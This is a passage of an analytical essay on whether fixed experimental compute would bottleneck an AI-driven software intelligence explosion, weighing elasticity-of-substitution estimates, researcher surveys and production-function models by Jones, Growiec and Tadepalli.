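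The size of this effect is less clear, as is the overall direction of the correction. Ho and Whitfill note that nobody knows whether a researcher who is twice as smart contributes as much as two ordinary ones. The returns to intelligence might be extremely high. But if we also measure research output in terms of intelligence, it has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would make the returns to research look lower.

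### The argument from implausible ceilings

Instead of using the economists' estimates, Forethought estimates the ceiling and works backwards to ρ. It asks how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of maximally superintelligent researchers joined a lab today and the lab got no more chips. These researchers could get more out of each trial, come up with much better ideas for algorithms and optimise every part of the software. Based on these possibilities and conversations with AI researchers, Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. If the starting shares are equal, values of ρ below −0.3 are then implausible and values below −0.2 somewhat implausible. Nearly all the economists' estimates would then be too low for AI research.

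This argument limits the combination of σ and the starting share. The table shows the lowest constant σ that allows a given ceiling for each of the three starting shares that writers on AI have used.

| Cognition's starting share | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 30 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| One-half | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Someone who believes that the ceiling is at least 10 can keep the manufacturing value of σ, 0.7, if they also believe that cognition's share is 0.7. But a share of one-third fits better with what is known about the labs' spending, and it would require them to raise σ to 0.85.

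Another option is to keep a σ of 0.7 at today's ratio but drop the assumption that it is constant. A ceiling above 30 would then mean that σ rises at some point as cognition increases. Forethought instead raises its estimate of ρ, but its intuition about the ceiling fits a rising σ just as well. If σ is 0.7 today and rises later, the first tenfold increase in cognition, early in a takeoff, brings a smaller speed-up than Forethought's range for ρ suggests.

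The intuition is hard to check. No lab has had anything like unlimited cognition, so the researchers Forethought consulted were imagining a situation far outside their experience. The list of possible improvements is a reason to expect a higher ceiling than in a factory, but it doesn't show whether the ceiling is 8 or 80. Forethought grants that a sceptic could reasonably defend a low ceiling.

### What eight researchers guessed

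Forethought also cites a survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everybody at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast. Better research taste, their term for skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, would by itself account for a factor of 3.25.

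The sixfold figure overstates the gain from improving a real lab, since a real lab already employs some of its best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that moving from today's staff to all-best staff captures half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, or 2.5-fold. A ceiling measured from today's pace must therefore be at least 2.5. With equal starting shares, this requires σ to be at least 0.57, which would rule out the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the wider economy but not the manufacturing estimate.

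The survey results are also consistent with both the manufacturing value (ρ = −0.4) and Cobb–Douglas (ρ = 0). With equal shares, a 2.5-fold speed-up means that the all-best lab has about 11 times as much cognition as the real one if ρ = −0.4, and 6.25 times as much if ρ = 0. To choose between the two, we would need to know how much ordinary cognition the best researchers are worth. Nobody asked the eight researchers this about their colleagues, and it's hard to see how they could have known.

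Kokotajlo and Lifland also have to extrapolate to say anything about superintelligence. They estimate a 25-fold speed-up from AI systems that match the best human researcher and are also faster and more numerous. They then imagine AI researchers who exceed the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median, and multiply two factors of 3.25 to get another tenfold speed-up. This applies a guess about the range of ability inside one company to minds outside the human range. They acknowledge the difficulty, comparing it to guessing the depth of the ocean from the first few steps off the beach.

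Their estimate for faster and more numerous researchers also implies an unstated elasticity. They began with a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median guess was that they would work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of the compute. They lowered this to 40% for frontier research, which needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Someone who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking, so research goes 30 × 22%, or about 7, times as fast. They then guessed that having 30 times as many researchers would triple that pace, to about 21 times the original.

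A CES function with constant returns to scale that fits the 40% and the 22% has a σ of about 0.74 and a starting share for cognition of about 0.7. For the combined 900-fold increase in cognition, it predicts a 17-fold speed-up, not far from 21. The fit is fragile, because 26% instead of 22% would have given σ = 1. Still, two forecasters who expect a very fast takeoff made guesses that imply nearly the same σ, without ever using the manufacturing estimate. They differ from Epoch mostly because they give cognition a larger share and add a bonus for better researchers.

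A third survey, which Kokotajlo and Lifland take from an earlier report, is the most relevant to a takeoff. In March 2024 it asked five current or former employees of frontier AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast, while compute grew at its usual rate. They guessed that overall progress would be between 1.5 and 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this to 10 for software alone, because about half of progress comes from training compute. A CES function with σ = 0.7 and equal shares gives 4.5 for the same 900-fold increase in labor. The employees' answers are somewhat more optimistic than the manufacturing estimate, but the gap is small compared with the spread of their guesses.

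### Whether such guesses are better evidence

The surveys have a clear advantage over the manufacturing data because they concern AI research and their respondents do that research. One survey also covers ability as well as numbers. But the samples are tiny, and the respondents were describing events they had never seen.

Their answers also depend on how the question is asked. The five employees also estimated the gains from particular improvements, such as debugging experiments before running them. When each employee's estimates were multiplied together, the geometric mean of the results was 14, almost three times their direct answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own guesses had the same problem. Combining separate improvements gave a 417-fold speed-up for AI systems that match the best human researcher, compared with 26 and 24 from the two survey-based methods. They decided that 417 felt too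 high and settled on 25. Forethought similarly rejects ceilings because they seem too low.

Forecasts from larger surveys can also depend heavily on definitions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

To improve surveys, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, advises defining the quantity carefully and asking managers or people who study productivity rather than individual researchers. It regards surveys as a cheap complement to trials and benchmarks. In an earlier pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten skilled forecasters for the probability that AI progress would more than triple in speed if AI systems matched top human researchers by 2027. A forecast like that has a defined outcome,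 so events may eventually show who was right, but nobody will be able to check a guess about unlimited cognition this way.

Because the surveys measure the right quantity badly and the factory studies measure a different one fairly well, a sensible forecaster would use both, keeping some weight on the factory estimates.

### How far a weak prior moves a forecast

Even weak evidence can change a forecast a lot when the possible outcomes are so far apart. Suppose a forecaster starts out equally confident in the three functions with ρ = −0.4, 0 and 0.2, and thinks economists would be twice as likely to find a low σ in factories if AI research also has ρ = −0.4 as if it has either of the other values. That finding raises the probability of ρ = −0.4, which gives a speed-up of only 5.6 times at a millionfold ratio, from a third to a half. The geometric mean of the forecast speed-up falls from about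 620 to about 190.

The strong claim requires the finding to be equally likely under all three functions. This could be true if substitution in factories had nothing to do with substitution in research, or if σ at today's ratio had nothing to do with σ further out. Both are strong assumptions, and a critic who says we know very little about extreme ratios has weak grounds for asserting either.

Forethought's own forecast reflects a prior of this kind. After allowing for compute bottlenecks, Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. It says the factory estimates alone would have implied a much lower figure, and it doubts whether it really disagrees with Epoch about the overall conclusion.

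The estimates are also a better guide to the early stages of a takeoff than to the later ones. At an input ratio of 10, a forecaster can reasonably expect σ to be close to its value today, but the choice between the three functions makes little difference because they give speed-ups of 2.4, 3.2 and 3.6. At a ratio of 1,000 they give 5, 32 and 96, and the forecaster has to know how σ changed over ten doublings of the ratio.

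## Why substitution may get harder as cognition becomes abundant

One view is that σ falls as the input ratio rises. A lab might easily replace experiments with thinking while it can still shift effort to work that needs few experiments, but much less easily once most of its effort is already there. If so, even a measured σ well above 1 would not rule out a later bottleneck.

The clearest version of this argument comes from a dispute about the whole economy. Here, remote work (anything people can do from home with a computer) corresponds to cognition, and on-site work corresponds to experiments.

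### A high elasticity from the pandemic

In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025), Matthew Barnett asked how much US output would grow if AI systems could do every remote task. Barnett used GPT-4o to classify the job tasks in a US government database, and it labelled about 34% of them as remote. Barnett then put that share into a CES function of remote and on-site work.

Barnett's evidence for σ came from the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to working from home, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, partly because millions of people stopped working altogether. Barnett argues that GDP would have fallen much further if remote and in-person work were complements. Fitting the CES function to US data since 2008 gave σ = 12.9, which Barnett says to take with "a huge grain of salt". As a cross-check, Barnett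 looked at substitution between skilled and unskilled labour, for which a review of 682 estimates found mostly values from 1 to 3, and perhaps 4 after correcting for publication bias.

Barnett considered two scenarios for a thousandfold increase in remote labour. If σ = 10, output increases by a factor of about 300. If σ = 0.5, a value taken from studies of food and other goods, output increases by a factor of only 1.5 to 3, depending on how many displaced workers move to on-site jobs. Barnett thinks the higher elasticity is more likely, but claims only that output would grow more than tenfold in that case.

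The exact value of σ hardly matters once it is well above 1. At σ = 4, the same function still gives about 240 times today's output. Barnett's forecast depends on σ staying above 1 throughout a thousandfold increase.

The pandemic is weak evidence even for today's σ. One critic replied that the tasks that moved home were the ones best suited to it, so they are little evidence about cleaners or surgeons, and that government stimulus propped up output. Barnett concedes that many people may have done the same remote-capable tasks from home, in which case nothing replaced on-site work. Barnett says this wouldn't change the conclusion, because a larger share of work would then be open to AI. But it could greatly change the size of the effect. With a remote share of 60% and σ = 0.5, unlimited remote work would multiply output by only 2.5.

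### Accountants and bricklayers

The critic's main objection applies even if σ is about 10 today. In the reply's model, consumers buy from an accounting firm, which uses mostly remote work, and a bricklaying firm, which uses mostly on-site work, though each needs some of both. Each firm's output is a CES function of the two kinds of work, and another CES function combines the two outputs.

When remote work becomes cheap, each firm can change its own mix of workers, and customers can also buy more accounting and less bricklaying. Oberfield and Raval (2020), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, show how these two responses add up for capital and labour in factories. Applied to the two firms, their formula is

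σ = (1 − χ) × σ_inside + χ × σ_between

Here σ_inside is the elasticity between remote and on-site work within each firm, and σ_between is the elasticity between the two firms' outputs. The weight χ (chi) measures how much the firms' mixes differ. It is 0 if they use remote and on-site work in the same proportions, and 1 if one uses only remote work and the other only on-site work.

With remote shares of 99% in accounting and 1% in bricklaying, the weight χ starts at 0.96, so σ depends almost entirely on the elasticity between firms. As remote work grows, nearly all spending shifts to accounting. Little bricklaying is then left to switch away from, so χ falls towards 0 and σ falls towards the elasticity within firms.

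The critic tried four sets of parameters, each with an initial σ of about 10. The output figures below come from solving the model's equations, with today's output set to 1.

| σ between firms | σ inside firms | Remote share of costs (accounting, bricklaying) | Overall σ at start | Remote work ×2 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 99%, 1% | 10 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 31.5 | 306 |
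| 10 | 0.25 | 99%, 1% | 9.56 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 31.3 | 228 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 99%, 1% | 9.56 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 31.3 | 61 |
| 44 | 0.01 | 75%, 25% | 10.14 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

When the elasticity inside firms is 0.01, each firm needs its two kinds of work in nearly fixed proportions. With the 99% and 1% shares, output still stays within 1% of the constant-elasticity path until remote work has grown a hundredfold. Output stops rising when remote work has grown about 190-fold, because almost every on-site worker is then supporting accountants and none are left to work with additional remote workers. The critic estimates the limit at about 50 times today's output, while the exact solution is 61 times.

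With shares of 75% and 25%, the limit arrives much sooner. After one doubling of remote work, output is 1.41 times today's, the same as under a constant σ of 10. Growth ends once remote work has roughly quadrupled, at 2.3 times today's output. (These shares imply that remote work starts at 42% of all costs, not the 34% that the critic intended, but correcting this would raise the limit only slightly.)

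When proportions inside firms are fixed, the limit is approximately the scarce input's share of all costs divided by its share in the activity that needs it least. On-site work is 58% of all costs in the last row and 25% of accounting costs, so the limit there is about 58/25, or 2.3.

The same rule applies to an AI lab. Suppose experiments take two-thirds of the lab's research budget but only 10% of the cost of its most thought-intensive work, such as making existing code run faster. If that work could replace every other kind of research, and always used experiments and cognition in the same proportions, abundant cognition could speed up the lab by at most about 6.7 times. If experiments made up only 1% of that work's cost, the limit would be about 67 times. A useful line of research that needed no experiments would remove the limit, as long as it kept yielding improvements.

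Output alone wouldn't show that such a limit was coming, but spending might. In the model with a limit of 61, σ has already fallen from 9.56 to about 4.6 by the time remote work has grown a hundredfold, although output looks almost the same as before. An economist who tracked how firms respond to prices could notice the change well before growth stopped.

### Why small changes mislead about large ones

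The two-firm model is a small case of a general problem. Hulten's theorem is a long-standing rule for small changes. In a competitive economy, if one industry becomes 1% more productive, total output rises by that industry's sales divided by GDP, in percent, and nothing else about the industry matters. David Baqaee compares electricity generation with the retailer Walmart in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021). Each has sales of roughly 3% of US GDP, so a small improvement in either has the same effect on output. But losing most of the country's electricity would be far worse than losing most of Walmart.

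The difference lies in what happens to the shares. If electricity became scarce, spending on it would soar, whereas shoppers would leave a struggling Walmart for other shops. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended Hulten's theorem to include these movements. For cognition, with experiments held fixed, the equivalent formula is

ln Y ≈ s₀ ln R + ½ s₀(1 − s₀)(1 − 1/σ)(ln R)²

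The first term is Hulten's theorem, which uses only cognition's current share. The elasticity σ enters in the second term because it determines how that share moves. If σ changes with the input ratio, the change first appears in the third term, which contains (ln R)³. This cube is tiny when R is close to 1, but exceeds 2,600 when R is a million, where ln R is about 14.

Baqaee and Farhi found that the extra terms almost triple the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. They also found that spending shifted toward industries with slow productivity growth, which reduced total US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. In a simulation of business cycles, the same effects amplify negative shocks and dampen positive ones, and a large increase in the supply of cognition would be a positive shock.

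However, their formula can't supply the missing forecast for AI, because it is also an approximation around today's economy. With equal starting shares and σ = 0.7, it gives the correct speed-up of 1.38 for one doubling of cognition. For a millionfold increase, it predicts that research would slow to about 4% of today's pace, while the CES function it approximates gives a fivefold speed-up. Forecasting the effect of such a large increase requires knowing the whole production structure.

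That structure also undermines the assumption that σ is constant. *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2018) treats an economy's production function as the outcome of many producers buying from one another, and derives the economy's elasticities from those of the producers. The economy's elasticities generally vary even if each producer's elasticity is constant.

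The critic also cites Baqaee and Farhi's benchmark elasticities as a reason to expect bottlenecks. They use 0.9 between the industries that consumers buy from, 0.5 between intermediate inputs and primary factors such as labour, and 0.001 among the intermediate inputs themselves. This is a different argument from the two-firm model, in which σ starts high and then falls. If these values applied to remote work, their average would be at most 0.9 today, not 10, and with remote work at 34% of costs, output could never rise more than about 42-fold. Baqaee and Farhi also chose these values to study business cycles, over which firms have little time to find new suppliers or methods. Substitution should be easier over the years that a large expansion of remote work would take.

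### An explosion that starts and then fizzles

If σ declines over time, AI progress could accelerate at first, starting an intelligence explosion, and then slow down after σ drops below 1. Whitfill has acknowledged this possibility in discussing the estimates for AI labs.

The fizzle may come some time after σ falls below 1. Cognition's share rises while σ is above 1, peaks when σ equals 1, and then starts to fall. Progress keeps accelerating until the share drops below b, the rate at which better algorithms make further ideas harder to find.

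Suppose cognition and experiments start with equal shares, b is 0.4, and each 1% improvement in algorithms supplies 1% more cognition. Suppose also that σ is 2 until cognition has grown tenfold and 0.5 after that. During the tenfold increase, cognition's share rises from 50% to 76%, and an economist who measured σ over this period would forecast an explosion that never stops. But progress stops accelerating once cognition has grown about 47-fold, when software is improving 2.3 times as fast as today. Progress then slows, and it returns to today's pace once algorithms have improved about 1,300-fold in total.

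This would fall short of the five orders of magnitude of software progress in Forethought's definition of a software intelligence explosion, but it would still bring three at or above today's speed. Whether such a fizzle is reassuring depends on what AI systems can do by the end of it.

### Objections to the two-firm model

The critic describes the model as highly stylised and chose its parameters to show that a late bottleneck is possible. Some of the values are hard to believe. To get an overall σ of 10 from firms with fairly similar mixes, the critic needed an elasticity of 44 between accounting and bricklaying, which means that a small change in price would lead customers to switch from bricklaying to accounting. Assuming an elasticity of 0.25 inside firms is less extreme, but output then still reaches 228 times today's level at a thousandfold increase, about three-quarters of what constant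 elasticity predicts. So the most dramatic results require almost no substitution inside firms.

Substitution can also be easier across many firms than within one. Oberfield and Raval estimate that the elasticity between capital and labour is roughly 0.3 to 0.5 inside US factories but 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole, because customers move between factories that use different mixes of the two. They also cite a 1955 result by the economist Hendrik Houthakker, in which producers that cannot substitute at all add up to a Cobb–Douglas economy if their productivities follow a particular distribution. Substitution in that economy comes from changes in which techniques are used.

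The overall σ can even rise as an input becomes abundant. If the two firms with remote shares of 99% and 1% instead have an elasticity of 10 inside them and 0.25 between them, the overall σ starts at 0.68, close to the manufacturing estimate. Under a CES function with σ fixed at that value, more remote work could never raise output more than 2.4 times. In the two-firm model, a thousandfold increase in remote work raises output about 240 times, because the bricklaying firm gradually comes to use remote work for almost everything and the overall σ climbs towards 10.

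Whether σ rises or falls in this model therefore depends on which elasticity is larger. If thinking can easily replace experiments within each line of research, a low overall σ today may understate what abundant cognition could do. But if a lab can only switch between lines of research, and each line still needs its usual number of trials, the lab faces a bottleneck later. No one has measured the two elasticities separately for AI research.

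Better AI could also change the elasticities. In *GATE review*, the economist Golub criticises Epoch AI's GATE model for holding ρ between human labour and AI constant, since the relationship will probably change as AI improves. In Golub's example, AI systems first do routine tasks, which makes experienced workers more valuable, and later manage or replace those workers. AI therefore shifts from complementing experienced workers to substituting for them, whereas a late bottleneck would make substitution harder over time.

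Another objection is that the economy can move resources to wherever they are scarce. The two-firm model already lets on-site workers leave bricklaying for accounting, which is why it allows any growth beyond the first few doublings. But it doesn't let displaced remote workers take on-site jobs. In Barnett's pessimistic scenario, moving half of them into those jobs raises on-site work by about a quarter and, with constant returns to scale, raises the limit on output by the same proportion. AI might also take over the on-site tasks. Bayesian Investor attributes the disagreement with Jones over weak links largely to different beliefs about how general-purpose AI will be.

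An AI lab has less room for either response during a software intelligence explosion. Its displaced researchers can't turn into chips, and more capable AI doesn't add chips, because the stock is fixed by assumption. The lab can move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. If half its research chips were already running experiments, this could at most double the number of experiments, and so at most double whatever ceiling they impose.

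## Why substitution may get easier as research methods adapt

Besides moving chips between existing uses, a lab could invent research methods that need a lot of thinking and few trials. A restaurant with one stove gains little this week from hiring five more cooks, but over a year the owner can change the menu to dishes that need a lot of chopping and little heat. The extra cooks then become much more useful, even with one stove. Economists would say that σ is higher in the long run than in the short run. If AI research works like this, an estimate of σ made before a lab changes its methods would be too low afterwards.

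### Rigid techniques and a flexible menu

Jones (2003) proposed the best-known version of this idea in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* to solve a puzzle about economic growth. US income per person had grown for 125 years without any trend in the growth rate, while computers and other equipment kept getting cheaper. Under standard growth theory, both can be true only if production is Cobb–Douglas in capital and labour (σ = 1). But most studies find a σ below 1, and capital's share of income, which would be constant at σ = 1, varies a good deal. In Denmark it rose from about 30% to about 40% in the last quarter of the twentieth century.

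Jones's solution is that the studies and the income shares reflect the short run, while steady growth reflects the long run. A production technique is an idea that works best at a particular mix of inputs. A firm that gets more capital per worker but keeps its old technique gains little, as if σ were well below 1, but in time it can switch to a technique suited to the new mix. The long-run production function is the envelope of the known techniques, meaning the most that any of them could produce at each input ratio.

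Jones also mentions another explanation, in which an existing machine needs a fixed number of workers, but firms can choose a different design when they replace it. Replacing machines wouldn't help a lab during a software intelligence explosion, because the lab gets no new chips, so it would have to rely on new techniques.

None of this explains why the long-run σ should be exactly 1. Jones calls that step "somewhat arbitrary" but offers a reason for it. *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones 2005) developed that reason further.

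### How rigid techniques add up to a Cobb–Douglas function

Jones wrote about capital and labour, but the argument works equally well for experiments and cognition. Suppose each research technique needs the two inputs in fixed proportions. Each unit of cognition can support u units of research and each experiment can support v units, so a technique using C units of cognition and E experiments produces the smaller of uC and vE.

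Researchers discover techniques at random. Each technique has a yield per unit of cognition and a yield per experiment, which follow independent Pareto distributions. If the lowest possible yields are 1, the chance that a new technique yields more than u per unit of cognition is u^(−p), and the chance that it yields more than v per experiment is v^(−q). The larger p and q are, the rarer very good techniques are.

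Once researchers know N techniques, about N × u^(−p) × v^(−q) of them beat both u and v. The best available combinations lie roughly where this number is one:

u^p × v^q = N

The best technique for a given lab wastes neither input, so uC and vE both equal output, Y. Substituting u = Y/C and v = Y/E gives

Y = N^(1/(p + q)) × C^(p/(p + q)) × E^(q/(p + q))

This is a Cobb–Douglas function in which cognition's share is p/(p + q). The envelope has σ = 1, even though each technique on its own has σ = 0, because a Pareto distribution thins out at the same percentage rate everywhere. A lab that accepts 1% less research per unit of cognition can always find a technique that yields about (p/q)% more research per experiment, however far it has already moved in that direction.

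Jones proves the result more rigorously and checks it with simulations. In one, 300 random techniques give an envelope in which capital's share is 0.336, compared with a predicted one-third. In another, each technique has a σ of 0.5 and the economy discovers nearly a million techniques over a century. Output per worker grows by 1.92% a year, close to the predicted 2%. Capital's share drifts down while the economy keeps one technique and jumps up when it adopts the next. Real capital shares don't follow this sawtooth pattern, and Jones acknowledges that the model can't fully explain them.

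The formula also implies that by the time a millionfold rise in cognition had made research at a lab with equal shares a thousand times as fast, each experiment would get a million times as much thought as today and would advance research as much as a thousand of today's experiments. A trial that now takes one researcher a day to design and analyse would get about 2,700 years of a researcher's time. Jones's account assumes that techniques that can use so much thought exist and that somebody finds them.

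### What happens if very good techniques are rarer

The envelope's shape depends on how quickly good techniques run out. Growiec (2011), in *A microfoundation for normalized CES production functions with factor-augmenting technical change*, replaces the Pareto distribution with the Weibull distribution, in which extremely good draws are much rarer. The chance of exceeding u is now e^(−u^k), where k sets the shape of the distribution. If both yields have the same k, and again in suitable units, the best combinations lie on the curve

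u^k + v^k = constant

The same substitution as before now gives a CES function with σ = 1/(1 + k), which is always below 1. If each technique allows some substitution of its own, choosing among techniques raises σ further, but still not to 1. The CES result also requires the two yields to be independent and have the same k. Without those conditions, Weibull draws give an envelope in which σ isn't constant.

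Growiec's reason for using the Weibull distribution is that a technology has many parts and may work only as well as the worst of them. The space shuttle Challenger exploded because of one cheap rubber seal. When the worst of a large number of independent draws decides the quality of a technique, that quality follows a Weibull distribution under fairly general conditions. For several common distributions of the parts, k is 1, and the long-run σ depends only on the elasticity within each technique:

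long-run σ = 1/(2 − σ within a technique)

Suppose the manufacturing estimate of 0.7 describes substitution within a single technique. The table shows how much research speeds up when starting shares are equal and experiments are held fixed.

| Techniques the lab can use | σ | Cognition ×1,000 | Cognition ×1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's technique only | 0.70 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
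| Many, with Weibull yields (k = 1) | 0.77 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 10 |
| Many, with Pareto yields | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

So adaptation could remove the ceiling or only double it, depending on the still undiscovered techniques in the far tail of the distribution.

A training method for an AI model combines data, architecture and code, and one bad part can ruin a run, which supports Growiec's assumption. But Growiec concedes that strengths in one part of a design can often cover weaknesses in another. In support of the Pareto distribution, Jones cites the economist Samuel Kortum's result that models in which growth comes from searching for ideas produce steady growth only with Pareto distributions. The long record of steady US growth is therefore some evidence for Pareto tails, at least over the range people have searched so far.

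An earlier paper by Growiec, *A new class of production functions and an argument against purely labor-augmenting technical change* (2008), finds that even then, very slight changes to Jones's assumptions overturn the Cobb–Douglas result (σ = 1). The paper keeps the Pareto distributions but lets a technique's two yields depend on each other.

Long-run data don't clearly point to a σ of 1 either. In *Empirical Essays on the Elasticity of Substitution, Technical Change, and Economic Growth*, Pereira used about a century of data for each of Japan, the UK and the US and found that σ differs from 1 and changes over time. Jones also cites a warning from the economist Pol Antràs that estimates near 1 typically come from studies that ignore technological change, which biases them towards 1. This is stronger evidence against a long-run σ of exactly 1 than against the general idea that σ rises as people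 adapt.

### Reorganising a lab in days or weeks

An economy may need decades to adapt to a new mix of inputs, but Forethought argues that an AI lab could adapt much faster. If millions of AI researchers arrived at once, progress wouldn't speed up much at first, as people who worry about compute bottlenecks would expect. But those researchers would also work on reorganising how research is done, and if they think very fast, the reorganisation could take "days or weeks". Outsiders might never notice the short-run σ and would see only a value close to 1.

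Some changes could happen that quickly, such as giving each trial more planning or having several AI researchers check every result. Others depend on processes that fast thinking doesn't shorten. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that training runs can take three months or more. A new training method whose benefits show up only in a full run can't become standard within days. A three-month run would also take up a quarter of the year that Forethought's definition of a software intelligence explosion allows. Labs might instead improve an existing model repeatedly after its main training run, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such workarounds can go.

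Forethought gives most weight to the related argument that a lab has many routes to better AI and needs only one to work. The lab might extrapolate from small trials, design much better ones, improve the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), or have models generate training data for their successors. Each route has its own σ, and the lab will choose whichever makes the best use of abundant cognition, so compute is a bottleneck only if it holds back every route.

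Such a route could stay hidden. Suppose a lab's usual methods have σ = 0.7 and equal starting shares, so more cognition alone can make research at most about 5 times as fast as today. A second route has σ = 1 and equal shares, but is only a tenth as productive today. The lab has no reason to use it, and anyone who studies the lab's choices will estimate σ at 0.7. Once cognition has grown about 2,100-fold, the second route overtakes the usual methods, and at a millionfold increase it makes research 100 times as fast as today. If the second route starts out only a hundredth as productive, it overtakes the usual methods after about 250,000-fold growth, and a millionfold increase makes research 10 times as fast.

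The neglected route therefore has to be reasonably good already and keep yielding improvements over the whole range. Better scaffolding, for instance, might bring large gains for a while and then run out. A long list of routes makes it more likely that at least one will last, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Several routes on Forethought's list still rely on trials to show which ideas work.

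Forethought stops short of σ = 1, but it says the choice of ρ within its preferred range, −0.2 to 0, makes little difference until cognition has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The choice starts to matter somewhat earlier than that. With equal shares, a thousandfold increase in cognition makes research 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0. At a 100,000-fold increase, the figures are 20 and 316.

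### Searching for techniques may take experiments too

Jones's proof gives the Cobb–Douglas function only in the limit as the number of known techniques grows without bound. With a finite number of rigid techniques, one of them gets the most research out of each experiment. If the number of experiments is fixed, extra cognition cannot raise research output above what that technique yields.

The same formulas give the number of techniques a lab needs. Suppose p and q are equal, and today's technique ranks equally high on both yields. The Cobb–Douglas function then holds only up to an input ratio of about N^(1/p), and the speed-up stops at the square root of that ratio. To reach a thousandfold speed-up at a ratio of a million, the lab must know roughly a million techniques if p is 1 and roughly a trillion if p is 2. The exponents in Jones's simulations lie between 2 and 5. A lab that knew only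 10,000 techniques, with p = 1, would follow the Cobb–Douglas path to a hundredfold speed-up and get no further.

More thinking would also help the lab find techniques, so N could grow during the takeoff. But if each candidate needs its own trial, a fixed stock of chips limits how fast N can grow, and the bottleneck becomes discovering techniques rather than using them. If AI researchers can reject most candidates by reasoning or with tiny trials, the search could go much faster. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and further research may improve their methods.

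The long-run σ for AI research therefore depends on how well thinking can replace trials in the search for new methods. This is the original question applied to developing methods, and we can't answer it from data on factories, because engineers there could build and test new processes as they adapted over the years. A lab in a software intelligence explosion would have to adapt with no increase in the hardware it uses for testing.

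### A ceiling that rises as AI takes over tasks

Research could also escape a low ceiling without any change in σ. Karthik Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides AI research into many tasks and holds the elasticity between them at 0.61. AI systems can do a share f of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. However plentiful AI labour becomes, research can't exceed

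ceiling = L × (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is what the human researchers would achieve on their own. When AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is about 6 times L. At 90% of tasks it is about 370 times L, and at 99% about 130,000 times. It rises so steeply because fewer tasks are left to hold research back and because people move into those that remain. Someone who used the correct σ but assumed a fixed division of tasks would predict a ceiling that research could soon pass.

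For an explosion, AI systems have to become more efficient (at rate η) and take over the remaining human tasks (at rate μ) quickly enough. With β for how fast ideas get harder to find and λ for duplicated effort, progress keeps accelerating only if

- λη > β, so that the supply of AI labour grows fast enough
- λμ > (1 − σ)β, so that the ceiling rises fast enough

Both conditions are necessary. If AI systems become more efficient but don't take on new tasks, human work eventually limits the lab's progress. Taking on new tasks without becoming more efficient just spreads the same AI labour more thinly.

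Tadepalli rewrites each condition as a return that must exceed 1, and estimates both returns from recent trends. Comparing growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers at AI labs gives a return on efficiency of 1.07, barely above 1. The return on capability is 3.45, based on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. According to METR, this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth to better software.

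All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli says this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to estimate that probability. The 49% also depends on the chosen ranges, not only on the trends.

In this model, the elasticity of substitution, σ, hardly matters, although it dominates the rest of the debate. Learning its true value would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 45% for learning how fast efficiency is improving. Even with σ = 0 and the other inputs at their central values, the return on capability would be about 1.35, still above the threshold. A low σ does little to prevent an explosion as long as AI keeps taking over the tasks that cause the bottleneck.

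But the model can't settle the argument about compute because, as Tadepalli states, experimental compute "appears nowhere in the model". The ceiling that rises is the one set by human labour, since AI systems can take over people's work but not the work of the chips that run a trial. If experiments were a separate input with the same σ of 0.61, and that part of research never shrank, unlimited cognition would speed research up by only about 1.9 times with cognition's share at one-third, or 3 times with equal shares. Adding such a bottleneck could rule out an explosion in many of the draws that now produce one.

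The model has another gap that works in the opposite direction. It treats AI systems that choose research directions better than any person only as more efficient at that task, so it leaves out whatever a lab would gain from better-chosen trials.

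## Measuring the response at today's margin instead of extrapolating

Cunningham and colleagues think a forecaster who only wants to know whether AI progress is starting to accelerate itself may not need σ at extreme input ratios. They think nobody yet understands how people, AI systems and experiments combine to produce research, partly because nobody knows how much intelligence itself contributes. But whether an acceleration can sustain itself today depends only on how research now responds to small changes. Labs could measure that response repeatedly as AI improves.

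### A condition made of three responses

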